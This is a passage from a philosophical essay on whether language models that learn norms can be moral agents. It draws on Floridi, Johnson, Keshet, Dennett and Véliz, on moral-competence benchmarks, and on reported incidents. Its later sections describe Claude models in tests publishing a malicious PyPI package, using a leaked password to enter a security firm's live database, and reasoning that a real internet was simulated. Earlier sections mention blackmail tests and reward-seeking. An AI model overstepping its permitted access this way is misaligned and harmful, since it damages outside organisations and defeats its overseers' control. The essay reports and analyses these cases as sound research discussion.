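The contrast shows that purposes affect how training generalises, but we can't infer that GPT-4o had a malicious purpose of its own. An actor can learn from the script that his character is a traitor without being one himself. The harmless purpose may also have protected the model less than it seems. Developers have used the same idea to stop models from learning to cheat more generally, by telling them during training that exploiting a faulty test is acceptable. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, warns that this might still reinforce reward-seeking but tie it to certain situations. If so, a model could look harmless on ordinary questions but misbehave in situations that resemble its training.

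### Whose approval, and whose good

Suppose that a model trained on careful ethical advice refuses to blackmail the engineer. Habit probably doesn't explain the refusal, because the model gave advice in training and never practised refusing blackmail. But it might refuse because it expects a grader to disapprove, because it has learned that Claude doesn't do such things, or because blackmail would hurt the engineer.

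We can't tell from the model's stated reasons which of these explanations is right. After the advice training, Claude Sonnet 4 would go through its options and describe blackmail as manipulative and unethical. But training had made it more likely to write that kind of passage, whatever was producing its decision. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers also gave sensible reasons for choosing stockings, but didn't mention the stockings' position on the table, which had influenced their choice.

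Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on documents about the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think, which is another reason for caution. Grusec and Goodnow make a similar distinction for children, who can understand their parents' message without accepting it. However, the models that had learned the constitution best also tended to blackmail less, so they had done more than memorise it.

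Researchers could combine the two lines of work by taking one model trained on ethical reasoning and another trained only on good conduct, then teaching some copies of each that graders reward blackmail and other copies that graders reward restraint. If the first model's behaviour depended less than the second's on what graders reward, training on ethical reasoning would have weakened its reward-seeking. This result isn't guaranteed, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their method would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating.

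Even a model that ignored graders might not be acting from concern for anyone. It might be keeping to its role, as a child says "please" because she thinks of herself as polite. Ward and colleagues' test could help distinguish these motives. Suppose a model urges a user to return a purse and says that the owner needs it to get home. Researchers could add that the owner is already home and safe. If the model then treats the matter as less urgent, the owner's need was probably part of the reason for its advice. If it still warns that the owner is stranded, it was probably just repeating the kind of reason that people give.

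## Whether machines that learn norms are moral agents

Even if all these tests showed that a language model urged people to return purses because the owners needed them, philosophers would disagree about whether it was a moral agent. They set different conditions for being one.

Two small good deeds make the conditions easier to compare. Four-year-old Ben finds a mitten at nursery and takes it to the girl who dropped it, because her hand is cold. A language model that handles complaints for an online shop finds that a customer has paid twice and refunds her, although she hadn't noticed.

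### Is good or bad conduct enough?

Floridi and Sanders set the least demanding standard for moral agency. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they counted something as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside prompt, and can learn to act by different rules. They counted an agent as a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil.

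They thought that whether something meets these conditions depends on how closely we look. One of their examples is MENACE, a machine that Donald Michie built in the 1960s from matchboxes and coloured beads to play noughts and crosses. A bead drawn from a matchbox determines each move. The operator adds beads of the same colour after a win and removes them after a loss, so MENACE learns from reward. Someone who sees only its moves over many games sees a player that improves, while someone who watches the operator sees a fixed procedure for handling beads. People who call a learner "merely conditioned" may likewise be describing the mechanism and ignoring how the learner's behaviour changes over time.

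Ben passes this test, and so does the shop's model. Its parameters normally stay fixed while it is in use, but it adjusts to what a customer has told it, which is probably enough adaptation to pass.

The obvious objection is that the test counts too many things as moral agents. Floridi and Sanders accepted that a search-and-rescue dog is a moral agent, even though the dog thinks it is playing a game. They replied that being the source of a good or bad act is different from deserving praise or blame for it. We can say that a program did something bad, and then repair, disconnect or delete it, without blaming it.

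Knoks and Slavkovik find the definition useful for engineers, but engineers could limit the harm from machines just as well without calling the machines moral agents. People who doubt that a trained machine could be moral want to know whether it deserves credit or blame, and Floridi and Sanders deliberately leave that question open.

### Whose intentions?

The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006) that behaviour is an action only if something like an intention causes it. A computer system matters morally because designers build their purposes into it and users run it for theirs, but it has no intentions of its own. On her view, Ben intended to return the mitten, while only the shop and the model's developers intended customers to get their money back.

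Johnson's claim that all the intentions belong to people fits a calculator better than a language model. When researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code, it recommended enslaving humanity, which no designer or user had intended. Johnson could reply that a chainsaw also does things nobody intended when it slips. But models often try another method when the first is blocked, which a chainsaw doesn't do. If an intention is only what Heyes and Dickinson looked for in rats, it is hard to maintain that models have none of their own. If it is something more, Johnson needs to explain what models lack.

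Keshet's argument from commitment gives a more detailed answer. Its steps, in order, are:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent who can undertake commitments.
2. Commitment requires *intrinsic intentionality*, meaning states that are about the world for the agent itself, and the capacity to regard one's actions as one's own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that responsibility requires.
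4. Language models have neither.
5. So they are not fit subjects of moral responsibility.

The first step is plausible. We blame someone for a deliberate lie but not for what happens during an epileptic seizure. Keshet's explanation is that only the lie expresses a commitment. The third step is less demanding than it sounds, because Keshet doesn't require free choices to be uncaused. The conclusion depends mostly on the fourth step, which Keshet supports with claims about how models learn, what their words refer to and how they produce text.

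Keshet describes a model that learns to predict human writing and starts sampling (picking words at random according to their probabilities) only after training. This is true of the first two stages of training but not of reinforcement learning, in which the model samples as it trains. The description therefore leaves out the stage that most resembles praise and punishment. Because of that stage, models learn from more than patterns in other people's sentences, though this doesn't prove that they act for reasons.

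Keshet argues that words defined only by other words never refer to anything in the world. Models that also process images and sound are an obvious counterexample. Keshet replies that these models still rely too heavily on text and often describe things that aren't there. Keshet may be right, but developers could reduce these faults, so they are weak support for a claim about what such systems are by nature.

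Keshet's paper *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* is named after the random draw by which a model picks each word. Suppose the shop's model gives a 95% probability to refunding the customer. It is then told that her bank has already returned the second payment, and the probability falls to 4%. The final draw is random in both cases, but it didn't cause the fall. Whatever caused it took account of a fact that counts against a refund. Operators can also remove the randomness by having the model always use the most probable word.

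Keshet is right that a random draw isn't a choice. But if noise in Ben's brain meant that he would return the mitten only 95 times out of 100, we wouldn't conclude that he had no reason for returning it. The important question is whether the process that sets the probabilities responds to reasons. Keshet denies this on the grounds that "statistical correlations" govern the model's behaviour, but here Keshet assumes that a statistical process can't also respond to reasons, which is the point in dispute.

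Keshet has better evidence in the way models treat promises. A model may write that people ought to keep promises and later defend breaking them, without treating either claim as binding. Four-year-olds are inconsistent too. Ben may demand fair shares and then grab the biggest slice, but his teacher can remind him the next day of what he said. Unless its developers have given it a record of past conversations, a model starts each new one with no trace of what it promised before, so it is hard to see how it could be committed to anything for longer than a conversation.

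### Dennett's robot

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett described predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and pursuing goals fairly rationally. This is the only practical way to play against a chess computer, since nobody can work out its next move from its circuits. Dennett held that a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way really does have beliefs and goals. Both Ben and the shop's model seem to meet this standard.

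People also adopt this stance when they shouldn't. Freire and colleagues discuss ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot whose users credited it with understanding and empathy. Dennett can answer that his test is successful prediction, and that someone who expected ELIZA to act on its supposed understanding would soon be disappointed. Keshet objects that even successful predictions show only that the stance is useful to us, since the system's states might still mean nothing to the system.

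Dennett used a thought experiment to challenge the view that a machine's goals are only borrowed from its makers. A person who wants to see the twenty-fifth century is frozen inside a robot built to keep them safe. The person can't foresee the dangers the robot will meet, so it has to find its own energy, make plans and change them. Dennett argued that if the robot's goals aren't real because they come from the person, then ours aren't real either, since natural selection built us as survival machines for our genes. Keshet could reply that genes don't mean anything, so we can't have borrowed meaning from them. But then meaning can arise from a process that has none, and Keshet would have to explain why training couldn't be such a process.

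Keshet's reply to functionalism is also too quick. *Functionalists* hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. For them, a belief is a state that perception produces and that combines with desires to produce action. Keshet answers that two systems with the same inputs and outputs may differ in whether their states mean anything to them. Functionalists can agree, because the causal roles they describe are mostly inside the system. They would want to know how a model gets from the customer's record to the refund.

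This shows that we can't rule out intention just by describing how a model produces words, but it doesn't prove that the shop's model is a moral agent. Dennett applied his stance even to a thermostat, so having goals in his sense can't be enough for moral agency.

### Does a moral agent have to feel anything?

Kenneth Einar Himma argued in 2009 that a moral agent must be able to choose freely, deliberate about what to do, and understand and apply moral rules. He thought each of these requires consciousness. Punishment also makes little sense for something that can't mind being punished. Himma concluded that a machine would have to be conscious to be a moral agent, but he didn't claim that this was impossible.

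Carissa Véliz reached a firmer conclusion in *Moral Zombies* (2021), arguing that algorithms can't act for moral reasons because they can't feel and so can't value anything. She compared them to philosophers' zombies, imaginary creatures that behave just like people but have no experiences. An algorithm can store "pain" on a list with a large number beside it, but in her view only someone who has felt pain can understand what it is to inflict it.

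Ben passes this test because he has had cold hands himself. But a newborn baby can feel too, so feeling can't be enough for moral agency. It is harder to decide whether feeling is necessary. A few people are born unable to feel physical pain, and they can still understand that it is wrong to break someone's arm. Véliz could say that they have suffered in other ways and can work out from that why it is wrong. The refund is a more awkward case for her, because the customer hadn't noticed the mistake and wasn't suffering. If the reason for the refund is just that the money belongs to the customer, it isn't obvious why someone would need to have felt pain to understand it.

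If moral agency requires feeling, we can't tell from a model's behaviour whether it is a moral agent. Researchers have no agreed test for experience in machines. A model's statements about its feelings are poor evidence, because it learned to write about feelings from people who have them, and developers may also train it in how to discuss its own.

### Acting for the right reasons

In 2015, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made an argument about autonomous weapons that also applies more generally. They imagined a racist who joins an army because he wants to kill members of a certain group, but who fights in a just war and kills only legitimate targets. Many people would still be reluctant to send him, because his reasons are terrible. Purves and his colleagues thought that a weapon that chooses its own targets is objectionable in a related way, because it doesn't act for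 good reasons either, however well it follows the laws of war.

Thomson and Scanlon would reply that the racist's motive is relevant to judging him but not to whether he may fire. Even if they are right, the example still matters for deciding who counts as a moral agent. On the view Arpaly and Markovits defend, Ben deserves credit because he acted in response to the girl's cold hand. He would deserve less if he had acted to get a sticker.

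Purves and his colleagues also argued that no list of rules could capture moral judgment, so a programmed machine couldn't exercise it. That argument is weaker now, because developers no longer have to write such a list. The argument about motive has held up better. We don't know whether the shop's model issues refunds because customers are owed money or because graders liked refunds, and the reward-seeking results make the second explanation a serious possibility.

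Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, tried to build responsiveness to reasons into a machine. In their example, a robot has to carry a parcel across a narrow bridge as fast as it can. People wander about, and the robot may knock someone into the water if it doesn't wait. Two rules state the reasons that matter:

- If someone is on the bridge, wait.
- If someone is drowning, rescue them.

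When the robot can't do both, rescue takes priority. A module called a shield determines which rules apply and removes every move that conflicts with them. Reinforcement learning then selects the fastest of the remaining moves. If the robot fails to help a drowning person, a "moral judge" tells it what it should have done and why, and the shield updates its rules.

This judge is more like a father who explains than one who only scolds. The robot can also justify its conduct better than an ordinary reward-trained system, whose only justification, as Knoks and Slavkovik point out, would be that it had maximised its reward. But the part that selects the moves still optimises only for fast delivery. It is as if Leo had Sam's grandmother beside him, holding him back whenever he was about to do wrong. The design also supplies the fact that someone is drowning, so the robot doesn't have to notice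 which facts matter. Baum and colleagues left testing the design for later work.

### Can a machine have the right history?

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argued in 2019 that a robot might have every ability a moral agent needs and still not be responsible for what it does. They relied on Mele's argument about manipulation. Engineers give a robot its values, so on this view the robot is in the same position as Beth after she was brainwashed.

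The comparison is inexact because Beth already had her own values, while a language model has none for training to override. In that respect, the model is more like a young child such as Ben.

Haji and Cuypers's test for early upbringing may work better here, since it considers what the learner can do later. Ben's parents will gradually lose their power over him, and he will meet people who disagree with them. If he still returns mittens at twenty, he will have had many chances to stop. The shop's model may write a thoughtful criticism of its own training, but this normally doesn't change how it handles the next customer, and its developers can retrain it whenever they like. That is how companies currently run their models. A system that could revise its values over years of experience would be harder to exclude from moral agency, though many people would also find it more alarming.

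### Good answers and moral competence

If acting for the right reasons is what matters, we still need a way to tell whether a model does so. To address this, Julia Haas and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in February 2026, distinguished *moral performance*, which is producing morally acceptable answers, from *moral competence*, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. "You can perform well but not understand," co-author Joshua May told his university's publication, UAB Reporter (2026).

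A model may have read the standard moral puzzles and the experts' answers, so it could imitate moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) discusses this as the *facsimile problem*. Haas and colleagues recommend testing models with unfamiliar cases, reworded questions, and changes to both relevant and irrelevant details. A competent model should change its verdict on lying to a husband if the lie protects a surprise party, but not if the lie is told on Tuesday instead of Monday. Haas and colleagues also point out that moral standards vary between cultures, which no test can remove.

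Researchers had already found that models did worse on less tidy cases. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from six language models with answers from ordinary people. Its first experiment used 12 cases from earlier research, in which the morally relevant facts were mostly obvious. Other people then judged pairs of answers without knowing who had written them. Four of the six models were better than people at identifying the morally relevant facts, and none was worse.

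In the second experiment, the researchers used 12 new cases that hid those facts among irrelevant details. This time, three of the models did worse than people at identifying the relevant facts, and none did better. Based on the scores, judges would prefer GPT-4o's answer to a person's about 58% of the time in the first experiment, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's only about 41% of the time in the second. Professional philosophers did no better than other people. The comparison slightly disadvantaged the models, because the researchers had selected the best human answer to each case.

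Those models are now well out of date. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 cases to eight newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They added irrelevant details, emotional stories or unrelated conversations, and used a program to measure how similar a model's lists of relevant facts were with and without the additions. On a scale with a maximum of 1, lists for the same case averaged 0.80 to 0.86, compared with about 0.61 for lists from unrelated cases. A much smaller model often scored no higher than the level for unrelated cases, so the measure can detect failure.

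This is good evidence that the newer models are hard to distract, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result. The models weren't compared with people, and a model that gave the same vague list every time would look perfectly stable.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) gives another reason for optimism. Earlier researchers had marked models' answers to moral dilemmas against checklists written by philosophers. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, three leading models earned 68–72% of the marks. When Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write the checklists themselves, they captured 84–89% of the philosophers' content. But a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, captured 86%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 84%. Writing a good checklist may therefore show that a model knows what people usually consider, without showing much about its judgment.

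Ben couldn't write a checklist, but he noticed the cold hand and did something about it. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar calls these two abilities analytical and practical competence, and says that either can exist without the other. Someone may know exactly what is right and have no inclination to do it. Most tests so far measure what models know about moral reasons, and Leo did not lack that knowledge.

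### The package that nobody authorised

Models' behaviour when they can act is better evidence of practical competence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests. In each test, the model had to find a secret on a fictional target's computers. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

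Claude Mythos 5 published a software package containing malicious code on PyPI, a public site that programmers install software from. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and one leaked a password that Mythos 5 used to get into a security company's live database. Anthropic believes that all 15 machines belonged to security firms that deliberately try out new packages.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the internet it had reached was simulated. In July, Anthropic had said that the models seemed to attack real systems because they believed this. It later concluded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims from the models' own statements, and ran further experiments, some of which restarted the model partway through the incident with altered evidence:

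- Shown the outputs from the incident one at a time, separate copies of Mythos 5 judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described only about 1% that way.
- At one important point, adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead about as often as before.
- A plain statement that it had reached a real machine on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route every time. In 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so.
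- A reminder to interact only with the systems named in the task made it stop at once in 90% of runs. If it had taken three more turns after the reminder, only 40% of runs stopped.

Anthropic concluded that the models had shown "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". It found no attempt to conceal what they had done.

### What "reckless" commits us to

Anthropic uses "recklessness" for a tendency to keep trying to complete a task even when this could cause harm. A robot lawnmower that keeps going through a flowerbed would arguably be reckless by this definition. In ordinary speech, and often in law, a reckless person knows of a serious risk and takes it anyway. Calling Mythos 5 reckless in that sense implies that it had some awareness of the danger.

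There is some evidence that Mythos 5 recognised that its actions might affect real systems. When researchers paused the record soon after it had committed to its plan and asked about this, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged the possibility. But the question itself may have brought the risk to mind, so the answers don't prove that the model was considering it without being asked. The case against Claude Opus 4.7 is clearer in this respect, because it recognised that its target was a real company. However, it assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional one. This mistake about permission is like Maja's mistake about the fertiliser, except that Maja had no warning and Opus 4.7 hardly checked its assumption.

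"Biased" is a more cautious word than "motivated", which Anthropic had used in August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Motivated reasoning needs a motive, such as wanting to finish the task, but a bias could have a more ordinary cause. Anthropic notes that much of its training takes place in simulated settings, so the models may have learned to conclude that they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. If so, "this is only a simulation" could have been close to a conditioned response. The reminder's effect faded, which also suggests that the model's own recent activity led it to continue. Anthropic did not find a definite cause.

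Concealing something means trying to keep others from knowing it, so looking for concealment in a model treats it as possible that the model has such an aim. Finding no concealment is reassuring about whether people can control the model, but it isn't evidence of good will. If Ben breaks a cup and leaves the pieces on the floor, he may be honest or he may not realise that anyone will mind. Mythos 5's answers also depended somewhat on who would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary questions, and in 27% when the question came as a private note.

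Fischer and Ravizza's account of responsibility gives a mixed result. The model could recognise reasons to stop and acted on the clearest ones, so it may barely meet their requirement of responding to reasons. It did much worse at taking responsibility. At one point it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, and when asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to 1–2% or less. An internal research model did better. It stopped its attack when it realised that the systems were real, and later acknowledged its biased reasoning. But it continued the attack in most reruns, so stopping may have been luck.

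Imagine an adult takes Ben into a real sweet shop and tells him it is a toy one. Ben fills his pockets. When the shopkeeper protests, he decides she is pretending. We might suspect he finds this belief convenient, and tell him so, but we would mostly blame the adult.

### Who answers for the harm?

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a *responsibility gap*. Their makers can't predict what the machines will do, so it seems unfair to blame the makers, and blaming the machines seems pointless.

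The September cases leave little gap in responsibility. Nobody predicted the package on PyPI, but Anthropic had already seen milder recklessness in earlier models, and it ran these tests without its usual safeguards. A dog's owner can be at fault for leaving the gate open without knowing whom the dog will bite. In August, Anthropic blamed its operational security as well as the models' behaviour. The outside partner that built the tests was responsible for the environment in which the connection was left open.

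In another case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately allowed internet access when it tested Mythos 5. Testers who allow access deliberately have more reason to monitor its use than those who allow it by accident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

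Deciding that Mythos 5 was a moral agent wouldn't excuse any of these people. Blame doesn't come in a fixed amount, and a man who talks a teenager into a burglary is no less guilty because the teenager is guilty too. Hakli and Mäkelä also considered whether a group of humans and robots could be responsible for something its robots couldn't be responsible for alone. The idea of group responsibility may suit a company whose staff and models work together, as long as the staff don't use the group to hide their own mistakes.

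Anthropic's treatment of its models looks more like Floridi and Sanders's repairs than like punishment. It changed their training, added monitoring and tested later models in a simulated version of the incident. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

Adults treat Ben partly in this way too. In England, a child under ten can't be guilty of a crime, and when his parents tell him off, they are mainly trying to improve him. But they also expect him to say sorry to the shopkeeper, give back the sweets and remember tomorrow what he did. A language model can write an apology, but it has no money to compensate the security company, and it may have no record of the break-in the next time someone uses it. For now, people have to pay the compensation and keep the record.
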